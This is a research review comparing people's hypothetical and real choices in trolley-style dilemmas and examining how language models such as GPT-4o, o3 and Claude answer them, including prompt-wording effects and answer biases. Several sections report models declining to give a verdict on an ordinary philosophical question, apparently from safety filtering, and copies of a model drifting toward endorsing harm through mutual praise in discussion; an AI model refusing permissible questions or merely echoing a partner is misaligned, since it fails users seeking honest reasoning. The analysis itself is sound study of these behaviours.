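Bostyn's group compared hypothetical and real choices in two studies with 794 participants, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. Participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, where they met three people with electrodes on their wrists. The three were working with the experimenters, but the shocks were real, painful but safe. Two of them would receive a shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Participants did this by walking up to that person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder, according to Bostyn in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

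This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The research paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay. Both descriptions are compatible with the mouse data, which were too imprecise to rule out a modest link. Participants' closeness to the people who might be shocked made no significant difference to their choices, nor did those people's gender.

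Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This could be true even though two thirds of people repeated their choice, if one option was popular both times. For example, if 79% chose it on each occasion and the two choices were unrelated, about 62% would choose it twice, about 4% would reject it twice, and the remaining third would switch.

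The reasons people gave are as informative as their choices. As the usual theories suppose, some wanted fewer people to suffer and others refused to actively harm anyone. But some left the pair to take the shock because two people could comfort each other, while the third was alone. Others said that fate had decided the seating and they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A participant who alternated to be fair would be recorded as accepting once and refusing once, despite following a single principle.

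This helps to explain why a sincere answer to a hypothetical dilemma can be a poor guide to action. A trolley story includes no companionship and no earlier round of shocks, so readers have no reason to weigh them. The weak link between answers and actions limits how well a questionnaire can predict what a person will do, but it isn't evidence that they answered dishonestly or that their answer had no moral content.

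People's choices also depend on which temptations a real situation adds. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people to choose between money for themselves and sparing someone else pain. People were more willing to hurt the other person when the money and the pain were real than when both were hypothetical. If people do more harm in a real experiment, that alone does not show concern for the greater good. Personal gain does not explain choices in the mouse and shock dilemmas, however, because participants had nothing to gain.

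### Destroying other people's bonuses

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced lives with money. Each of 301 online participants saw 15 pictures of a trolley heading for bags that held other participants' one-dollar bonuses, with zero to five bags on each track, and could pull a lever to divert the trolley. The researcher drew one scenario at random for a group of participants and carried out one member's decision, so the others could lose their dollar but the decision-maker could not.

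All the participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the outcome with the fewest deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the outcome with the fewest lost bonuses. But this difference includes scenarios in which one track was empty and nobody had to lose anything. When there were bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant. Part of the link may therefore come from a lasting habit of reading carefully and picking the sensible option, rather than from a view about sacrifice. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also more likely to minimise losses, which fits this explanation.

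Dickinson's scenarios include a real-money version of the congruent dilemma, in which pulling the lever destroys more bonuses than it saves. If callous people accept sacrifices because they like causing harm or do not care what it achieves, they should pull the lever more often here. Participants who scored higher on a combined measure of psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism did not pull it more often. If anything, they were less likely to stand by when pulling the lever would have saved bonuses. This looks more like a weak reluctance to intervene than indifference to results, though losing a dollar is much less serious than being injured. Bostyn and Roets's objection about the meals also applies here, because the experiment supplied the bonuses.

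### Giving up something of one's own

Someone who impartially maximises the good should be willing to sacrifice themselves as well as others. Simpson (2024) used process dissociation to study this in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*. In one of ten new pairs of stories, you can drive off a cliff to avoid hitting five people in one version, and one person older than you in the other. Someone who would die for the five but not for the one gets a high score for self-sacrificial utilitarianism. Someone who would die in both cases gets a high score for altruism, which Simpson defines as self-sacrifice whether or not it does the most good.

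Separating altruism from self-sacrificial utilitarianism matters because Conway and colleagues found in 2018 that willingness to sacrifice oneself went with D, the score for rejecting harm. In Simpson's first study, with 168 students, D was related only to altruism (0.22) and U only to self-sacrificial utilitarianism (0.23). So people who give weight to the number of lives saved when someone else will die tend slightly to do the same when they would die themselves. This is some evidence of a concern with outcomes that extends beyond cases of harming others. But both scores also went with better performance on the arithmetic problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test, so a general readiness to compare quantities could produce the link without any special concern for other people.

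Imagining driving off a cliff requires no real sacrifice, so in two further studies Simpson had people play a public goods game. Players choose how much of their money to put into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. In a typical version with four players, each dollar contributed becomes two, so the contributor loses 50 cents and the other three gain $1.50 between them. In Simpson's third study, people with higher U scores gave more when the game was played once, as did people with higher scores for self-sacrificial utilitarianism. The fourth study replicated this link with a prediction registered in advance.

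Here U predicts a real sacrifice, which is hard to explain if U reflects only a willingness to see others harmed. But the sacrifice is small, and it benefits fellow players who may contribute in return. Simpson acknowledges that U does not correlate with charitable giving, which would be closer to impartial concern for strangers. He also cites a 2022 study by Amormino and colleagues in which the impartial beneficence scale predicted kidney donation and the instrumental harm scale did not. Few real acts are more impartial or demand a greater sacrifice than giving a kidney, so this result supports Kahane's separation of the two attitudes. However, the impartial beneficence scale includes a statement about the duty to give a kidney, which anyone who has given one is likely to endorse.

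### Refusing in order to look trustworthy

People may also answer hypothetical dilemmas partly to influence what others think of them. If you say you would push a stranger off a bridge to save more lives, your friends may trust you less. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies in which people thought those who refused such sacrifices were more moral and trustworthy, and preferred them as partners. Participants also trusted them with more money in a trust game, where the money one player hands over grows and the other player decides how much to return. The researchers suggested that moral intuitions so often oppose using people partly because those who have such intuitions are more attractive partners.

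Everett, Crockett and other colleagues qualified this in 2018. People also preferred partners who put those close to them before strangers, but this preference was weaker and did not extend to choosing a political leader. Impartiality can therefore also make people trust someone less, even when it involves no violence.

On this account, a person may have learned to detest the push because such feelings are rewarded, and still refuse sincerely. Bostyn and colleagues suggest a more calculated motive, that wanting to appear virtuous may affect hypothetical answers more than real choices. That would fit the drop in refusals from 34% in the hypothetical case to 16% when the mice were real. But the experimenter stayed in the room during the real choice, so students who wanted to look kind were being observed then too, and most students still pressed the button.

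If some people reject the sacrifice because they want to make a good impression, questionnaires understate how many people think saving more lives justifies the harm. People high in psychopathy might also accept the sacrifice more often partly because they care less about what others think of them, and not only because harm repels them less. Asking the same people to answer once anonymously and once in front of a prospective partner would help to separate these explanations. If concern for reputation produces the link between psychopathy and acceptance, the link should weaken when nobody is watching, but if a weak aversion to harm produces it, it should stay the same.

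In a commentary on the mouse experiment, Białek and two colleagues (2019) argue that hypothetical dilemmas can show how we judge other people's decisions, even if they predict poorly what we would do ourselves. Few of us will ever have to divert a shock or a trolley, but we regularly judge those who make such decisions, including doctors and generals.

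## What do language models answer, and how stable are their answers?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, claim that the models behind ChatGPT give more utilitarian answers as they get better at logic. They compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and o1-mini, a reasoning model that generates intermediate steps first. The reasoning model accepted the sacrifice far more often in both Switch and Footbridge. Because Greene links acceptance to deliberation in people, they asked whether better reasoning also makes models more likely to decide by counting lives.

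The researchers used one prompt (the text a user sends to a model) for each dilemma. The first began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The second did the same for pushing the person in the Footbridge Dilemma. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For this reason, the researchers sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times. The percentages show how likely one model is to give a particular answer to one prompt, not how a population of 1,000 respondents would answer.

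| Answer | GPT-4o, Switch | o1-mini, Switch | GPT-4o, Footbridge | o1-mini, Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the sacrifice | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| Refuses the sacrifice | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| Discusses it without a clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Declines to answer | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Over 80% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch in both the Moral Machine data and Hauser's survey, so o1-mini gives the usual human answer more uniformly than people do, and GPT-4o is the model that differs from them. Pfeffer and colleagues instead describe GPT-4o's answers to Switch as similar to people's in surveys, and think o1-mini is unambiguous where people are divided. The Footbridge result is more interesting, because o1-mini accepted the sacrifice twice as often as it refused.

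o1-mini may also be unusual among reasoning models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that o1-mini almost always spared the larger group in dilemmas about self-driving cars, while o1, the standard model in the series, followed the same pattern as GPT-4o. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few dilemmas and did not vary their prompts.

### The same question in other words

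Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. The reasoning models replaced o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. All four models date from July 2024 to April 2025, so they are well over a year behind OpenAI's current models.

When each model received each dilemma 1,000 times with the original prompts, the reasoning models again accepted the sacrifice more often than GPT-4o. In Switch, o3-mini accepted it every time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, accepted it in 99% of its answers.

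Himmelreich then sent each model 100 requests in each of four wordings: the original, one that put "No" before "Yes" in the instructions, one that told the story in full instead of naming the problem, and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model accepted the sacrifice.

| Dilemma and model | Original | "No" before "Yes" | Story told in full | "Morally permissible?" |
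|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o can refuse the sacrifice in Switch as well as avoid the question. When Himmelreich asked it "Should you pull the lever?", it gave a clear verdict 97% of the time, accepting the sacrifice in 38% of its answers and refusing it in 59%. He is therefore only partly right to conclude that all four models favour the sacrifice in Switch once the prompt no longer interferes, and that GPT-4o's low acceptance rate came from its failure to answer. There is no reason to treat the two wordings that produced near-total acceptance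 as the true measure of its view.

The wordings also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being something one should do. A model could therefore answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. This could explain GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% in Footbridge, though another of Himmelreich's tests makes it hard to trust any of this model's answers.

In that test, he asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offered the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". A model that accepts the sacrifice should now say no. o3-mini did so every time, and o3 did in 89% of its answers. GPT-4o-mini said "Yes, don't pull the lever" in 91%, although it had accepted the sacrifice every time under the original wording. Himmelreich uses GPT-4o-mini as a counterexample to the idea that reasoning produces acceptance, but its answers are weak evidence about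 sacrifice because it mostly said yes to both questions. However, it nearly always said no to "Should I push the person?", so it doesn't say yes to everything.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, even when the question hardly changed. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and found that their answers broadly matched people's preference for saving more lives. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models'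 moral judgments could not be upheld.

### When a model gives no verdict

In Himmelreich's test of four wordings, GPT-4o accepted the sacrifice in 14 of its 100 answers to the original Switch prompt, refused it in 17 and did not engage with the dilemma in 69. Counting non-engagement as refusal would give a refusal rate of 86%, while excluding it would give an acceptance rate of 45%, based on 31 answers. Neither rate would lead anyone to expect that the same model accepted the sacrifice in all 100 answers when the prompt told the story in full.

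A model that replies "I'm sorry, I can't answer that" has recommended neither option, unlike a person who refuses the sacrifice, who has judged that the lever should stay where it is. OpenAI trains its models to avoid some kinds of content and may also filter their answers, and a request for advice about killing someone could trigger either safeguard, however many people the killing would save. Pfeffer and colleagues thought content restrictions were the most likely reason o1-mini so often declined to answer in Footbridge. Himmelreich reports that some of the answers he collected were questions about which version of the problem the user meant.

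GPT-4o often declined to give a yes or no about someone's death, but it stopped declining when the prompt described the same deaths in more detail. This suggests that it had not been declining because the choice was too grave, which counts against the objection that declining is itself a moral response, perhaps a wise one. Himmelreich answers the objection by noting that GPT-4o often apologised for not answering and then discussed the dilemma at length. This is weaker evidence, since a thoughtful person might do the same.

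Leaving out the times a model declines to answer can also mislead, because we can't tell which verdict it would otherwise have given. In Footbridge, o3-mini declined to answer 86% of the time under the original wording and 52% when "No" came before "Yes". The whole difference came from responses that rejected the sacrifice, which rose from 12% to 46%. When the prompt included the full story, o3-mini always gave a verdict, and it accepted the sacrifice 71% of the time.

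Even the line between declining to answer and discussing the dilemma is uncertain. In Himmelreich's first run, 299 of GPT-4o's 1,000 answers to Switch opened with an apology and then discussed the dilemma. Counting those answers as declining rather than discussing raises the share that declined from 14% to 44%, but doesn't change the shares that accepted or refused the sacrifice. The safest approach is to report the two categories together, which gives 49%.

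Some researchers deal with refusals by insisting on a choice. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on dilemmas that people had already answered. When a model declined to answer, the researchers sent a follow-up telling it to choose one of the options. This leaves no missing answers, but the answers obtained this way are responses to a different and more insistent prompt.

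### Nine days later

Himmelreich collected 1,000 answers from GPT-4o to the original Switch prompt on 5 March 2026 and another 100 on 14 March. Acceptance fell from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version both times. Chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand times. In the first session, acceptance was 30% in each quarter of the answers.

Pfeffer and colleagues had used the same version and the same prompt, so there are three sets of results to compare.

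| | Pfeffer and colleagues | Himmelreich, 5 March | Himmelreich, 14 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the sacrifice | 41.5% | 30.3% | 14% |
| Refuses the sacrifice | 30.7% | 20.7% | 17% |
| Non-engagement | 27.8% | 49.0% | 69% |
| Acceptances as a share of clear verdicts | 57% | 59% | 45% |

The figures in the last row vary much less than those in the first. The last row's final figure is based on only 31 verdicts and could easily differ from the other two by chance. GPT-4o mainly changed in how often it gave a verdict, and there is little sign that it came to favour the sacrifice less.

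Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI altered its safety filters or something else in the system that delivers the model's answers. He could not check, because he had not saved the code that OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify that system's configuration. Researchers who report only a model's name and version have therefore not fully described what they tested.

### What remains of the difference in Footbridge

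When given the full description of Footbridge, the two reasoning models accepted the sacrifice in 71% and 43% of answers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. The original prompt had mostly hidden this large difference because models often didn't engage with the dilemma. Himmelreich therefore considers Pfeffer and colleagues' claim partly confirmed for Footbridge.

This result is less impressive given the answers to the other wordings. When the question was whether pushing is permissible, GPT-4o-mini accepted it most often and o3 accepted it in only 9% of answers. Under the original wording, o3's refusals of the sacrifice outnumbered its acceptances eight to one. The four models also differ in size, training and age, so reasoning may not explain the differences in their answers.

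A fairer comparison is between one model with reasoning switched on and the same model with it off. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 18 dilemmas and used ratings to calculate a score from −1 (following the moral rule) to 1 (choosing the option with the greater benefit). Maximum reasoning moved the score by only 0.06. This is only one model, but it is far newer than o1-mini.

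### A preference for doing nothing, or for saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked whether models share people's reluctance to act. In their first study, they compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the others, which set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did.

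A second study, with 490 people, repeated this result. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the study also found a bias toward answering no in every model except GPT-4o, but not in people. Rephrasing the question could therefore change these models' decisions even when the physical act stayed the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that when the dilemmas were more natural, the models still showed both biases, while people showed neither.

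A model biased toward inaction or toward answering "no" will often refuse the sacrifice, even if the rule against harm has no influence on its answers, because refusing usually means both doing nothing and saying no.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering, and a friend can kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word. In the second, he will go ahead unless the driver stops him. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it favours inaction rather than either outcome. The share of pairs with two such answers ranged from 6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for its Gemma 3 12B. A model that answered by tossing a coin would say no twice in 25% of pairs and yes twice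 in another 25%, but most of the models said yes twice in less than 10%.

Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, for example, the rate was 49% for the small model and 11% for the large one. Most of the eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a leading model by the time the paper appeared.

The high rates partly reflect the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues kept those on which versions of a model told to follow different moral philosophies had disagreed. The average rate was 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of the full set. A more serious problem is that doing nothing always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no", both of which Cheung and colleagues had found.

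### Newer models

Huang's experiment is the best evidence on recent models. It covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, all from 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released flagship models that are only months newer. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas, some taken from Cheung and colleagues.

A language model can answer "yes" because of a moral judgment, but also because of a bias toward the word itself, toward the option listed first, or toward agreeing with whatever the question proposes. To separate these causes, Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, swapped the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

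Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had the largest overall bias. With reasoning off, it chose the option with the greater benefit 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering yes than when it meant answering no. The words yes and no accounted for 70 of these points, and the order of the answers accounted for the other 21. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because some of the model's answers were unusable. Turning reasoning on removed most of the bias.

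GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same comparison, with a gap of 8 points that could be due to chance. But with neutral labels, it chose an option 42 points more often when choosing it meant affirming what the question proposed. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, a bias towards the word "no" can hide a bias towards affirming. This model would have passed the usual check, which is to reverse the question and see whether the answer reverses too. With more reasoning, the bias towards affirming shrank to 22 points.

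The wording of the question changed the models' answers most when their ratings barely favoured either option, and made little difference when their ratings clearly favoured one. GPT-4o seems to fit this pattern in Himmelreich's experiment, since it never accepted the push in Footbridge under any of the four wordings.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. Both classifiers recognised a decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers, and they never put the same answer on opposite sides. The decisions correlated closely with each model's ratings (median 0.87). The recent models therefore have fairly stable verdicts on these dilemmas, and much of their apparent inconsistency comes from having to answer yes or no. None of them always accepts or always refuses, and they largely agree on which dilemmas most favour the sacrifice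 or other rule-breaking.

Huang's results are more encouraging than Himmelreich's, but he kept the stories fixed. The dilemmas are well known and may have been in the models' training data. He also reports that one model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, so stability over time remains a problem.

### Changing the facts of the case

A verdict should change if a morally relevant fact changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third made the people at risk family or friends of the person deciding. They gave these to 22 models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude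 Sonnet 4.5, which are at least a year old. To reduce the effect of wording, they averaged over three forms of the question and both orders of the answer options.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Most variations made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, and spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect. The effects ranked differently in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, where people shifted by 12 points when those at risk were close to the agent, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefit was explicit.

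On average, the models also shifted towards family and friends, which is hard to reconcile with impartial maximisation. Newer models from most companies, including OpenAI, were more likely to keep to the rule than older ones, and turning reasoning on made little difference. Many of these rules don't concern killing, so these results don't refute Pfeffer and colleagues' claim about Footbridge, but they are evidence against a general move towards utilitarian answers.

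In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 27 more unusual scenarios from the online game Absurd Trolley Problems. They framed each scenario in ten ways, for instance by telling the model to follow utilitarianism, deontology or loyalty to family. They collected only one answer for each combination of model, scenario and framing, 3,780 in all, so the results cannot show how often a model would repeat its answer. The prompt also ordered the models to answer "without evasion", so the results cannot show when they would have declined. Some scenarios are badly garbled, such as one in which pulling the lever kills a man "instead of five" although the trolley was heading only for him.

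Language models give uniform verdicts when the scenarios are clear. Every model in the published comparison turned the trolley to save five people, killing one, as did 73% of the game's players. Every model also turned it when doing so would kill four to save five, as did 68% of players. When the only way to save the five was to turn the trolley onto oneself, every model did so, but only 38% of players did. Cheung and colleagues also found models more altruistic than people. But a model has no life to lose, so its choice to sacrifice itself is much weaker evidence of impartial concern than a person's would be.

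## Do the methods that separate motives in people work on language models?

A person's answer to a single dilemma reveals little about why they gave it, so psychologists developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, process dissociation and the CNI model. A language model's answer is no more informative, and researchers have begun giving language models some of the same tests. The formulas will turn any set of answers into scores, but a language model's scores may not mean the same thing as a person's.

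### The Oxford scale

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the Oxford scale to 15 models. They presented the work at a conference in 2024, so all the models are now at least two years old. Each model rated its agreement with the nine statements from 1 to 7, ten times in each of six wordings, some of which reversed the order of the options. The table compares several models with the 282 people from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*.

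| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm. The evidence is stronger for the second claim. Of the 11 models with usable scores for instrumental harm, nine scored significantly lower than people and only Yi 6B scored significantly higher. On impartial beneficence, 11 of 14 models scored higher than people, ten of them significantly. The other three, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, were among the most capable models in the study, and on average they disagreed slightly with the statements about impartial beneficence. Marraffini and colleagues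 also note that larger models endorsed beneficence less.

A person who scored high on beneficence and low on harm would seem kind and unwilling to hurt anyone. A model could get the same scores because its developers trained it not to endorse torture or the killing of innocent people, which only the harm statements mention. *Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 strongly resisted causing harm for a greater benefit, and suggests safety training as the likely reason. The model's answers shifted significantly when the dilemmas concerned inaction instead of action, so its resistance may partly be a reluctance to endorse acting.

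Models may also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues in which models endorsed both a personality statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the scale. Agreement counts as the utilitarian answer for all nine Oxford statements, so this bias would raise both the beneficence and harm scores. It could explain some of the high beneficence scores, but not the low harm scores.

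Reversing the order of the options cancels out a preference for a position in the list, but not a bias towards agreement, because the statement stays the same. The averaged score can also mislead. Suppose a model always picks the fifth of the seven options. Its answer means slight agreement (5) in one order and slight disagreement (3) in the other, so its average is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of their 30 scores because the answers varied too much, but they kept scores with standard deviations of up to 1.85. This model would therefore pass their check and appear to have a neutral moral view.

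The nine statements have been public since 2018, so they may be in the models' training data. Marraffini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write new statements, and kept 90 after three experts on utilitarianism assessed them. Nine models answered these, and in 17 of 18 comparisons their average was reliably within one point of their average on the original statements, so the models were unlikely to be just repeating memorised answers. However, GPT-4 was given the originals as examples when it wrote the new statements, and Marraffini and colleagues did not test the new ones on people, so there is no human average to compare with the models' scores on them.

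### What happens when models discuss a dilemma

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used the Oxford scale and dilemmas from the CNI questionnaire to explain why models' verdicts changed after group discussion. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three Qwen models. Working alone, a model wrote an argument about a dilemma and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 to 7. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus, then each copy gave a private rating.

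In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to save five people, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high after a discussion. All six models' ratings rose, although GPT-4.1's rose reliably only in groups of three. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Models working alone gave average ratings from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ, a Qwen model), so models that gave higher ratings after a discussion were often only condemning the act less severely.

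The preprint includes one full discussion between two copies of the model. In the dilemma they discuss, an enemy doctor will kill both of your children in experiments unless you bring him one of them. The first copy rated handing over a child 2, the second replied with 3, and the next two ratings were 4 and 5. By the end both gave 6, and one raised its private rating to 7. After the first few messages, the copies mostly praised and repeated each other's points, which looks more like mutual encouragement than a more careful comparison of outcomes.

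A later experiment, which Keshmirian and colleagues describe on their conference poster, also suggests that the effect of discussion depends on the partner. Acceptance ratings rose after a model talked to a copy of itself but fell after it talked to a different model. They also fell when the researchers told one participant to reason as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, but rose even when both were told to reason as deontologists. Pairing models of different sizes produced the largest rise, so mixing models did not have a consistent effect.

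People also become more accepting of such sacrifices in groups. Using the CNI model, Marta Rokosz and colleagues found in 2025 that groups were more sensitive to consequences but no less sensitive to norms and no less averse to acting. Keshmirian and colleagues wanted to know whether the same explanation applies to language models.

### Did impartiality rise or fall?

Keshmirian and colleagues write that, across all the models, impartial beneficence increased significantly in groups, but their results for the individual models do not support this. The table shows differences in log-odds, the scale used by the statistical model. A positive figure should mean that a language model agreed more with the statements after a discussion than it did alone.

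| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 (not significant) | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 (not significant) | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

Endorsement of instrumental harm rose significantly in five of the six models, while endorsement of impartial beneficence rose significantly in none and fell significantly in three. Taken at face value, the table suggests that discussion made models more tolerant of harm without making them more impartial, which is much closer to rule rejection than to impartial maximisation.

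The signs may be reversed. Impartial beneficence would then have risen in three models, as the text implies, but endorsement of instrumental harm would have fallen in five. It would be odd for groups to endorse harm less on the Oxford scale while finding it more acceptable in personal dilemmas. A sign error is still plausible, because the preprint also describes two shifts on the CNI dilemmas as increases in utilitarian judgment but gives them negative estimates.

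Checking the models' arguments does not resolve the question. People rated how much a sample of the arguments supported a utilitarian approach, and their ratings correlated with the models' acceptability scores at 0.58. For instrumental harm, the correlation was −0.39, which could mean the scale was reversed, but it was based on only six arguments.

Keshmirian and colleagues still mention "enhanced impartiality" in the published abstract as one explanation for the shift. Their poster describes GPT-4.1 as more "beneficence-oriented in groups", although the preprint's table shows a significant fall for that model. Comparing the original ratings from the two conditions could settle the matter. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that acceptance rose in personal dilemmas, but not that impartiality caused the rise.

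### CNI dilemmas without CNI scores

In their preprint, Keshmirian and colleagues compared the ratings models gave alone and in groups for each of the four versions of the CNI dilemmas, but did not report estimates of C, N or I. When they combined the models, ratings changed significantly for only one version, the one in which acting both follows the norm and has the better outcome. They inferred that discussion had made the models more sensitive to consequences but had not changed their sensitivity to norms or their preference for inaction.

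This conclusion does not follow from the CNI model. The table shows how often a respondent would act if N were 0.4, I were 0.5, and discussion raised C from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Version | Acts when C is 0.3 | Acts when C is 0.4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm opposes acting, outcome favours it | 51% | 58% | +7 |
| Both oppose acting | 21% | 18% | −3 |
| Both favour acting | 79% | 82% | +3 |
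| Norm favours acting, outcome opposes it | 49% | 42% | −7 |

Whatever the values of N and I, a rise in C increases acting in the first version at least as much as in the third. So if discussion had made models more sensitive to consequences, the change should have been at least as clear in the ordinary sacrificial version. The comparison is only approximate because the models gave ratings from 1 to 7, while the CNI model predicts choices. But the one significant result was also weak (*p* = 0.045) and was one of four comparisons.

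The descriptions of individual models have similar problems. Keshmirian and colleagues call Llama 3.3 an "outcome optimizer", but also report that its groups became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes. A model that approves more of both good and bad outcomes has not become more sensitive to the difference between them. The preprint describes GPT-4.1 as "generally deontological", while the poster describes it as having "an impartial utilitarian profile". Fitting the CNI model to the language models' choices would at least show whether these labels describe anything more than a general rise in approval.

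### When declining looks like a moral principle

Process dissociation can detect a respondent who approves of everything, but it cannot distinguish moral judgments from non-answers. It uses the share of harms a respondent rejects when the benefit is small (*r*₁) and the share rejected when it is large (*r*₂). U is *r*₁ − *r*₂, and D is *r*₂ / (1 − U). The table shows the scores of five hypothetical models when a researcher counts every non-answer as a rejection of harm. Without non-answers, the last two models would each reject 90% of harms with a small benefit and 50% of those with a large one, giving a U of 0.40 and a D of 0.83.

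| What the model does | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves the act | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Never answers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Declines half of all the dilemmas | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Declines 90% of the dilemmas with a large benefit, and no others | 90% | 95% | −0.05 | 0.90 |

The model that always approves gets the same scores as the egoist who gives the rule against harm no weight, even if it just says yes to every question. If the researcher asked whether the act was wrong, saying yes every time would produce a D of 1. The model that never answers looks like a perfect deontologist, although it has not judged any cases. In the last row, U is negative, which is impossible for a probability, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong, but the scores in the fourth row show no such sign.

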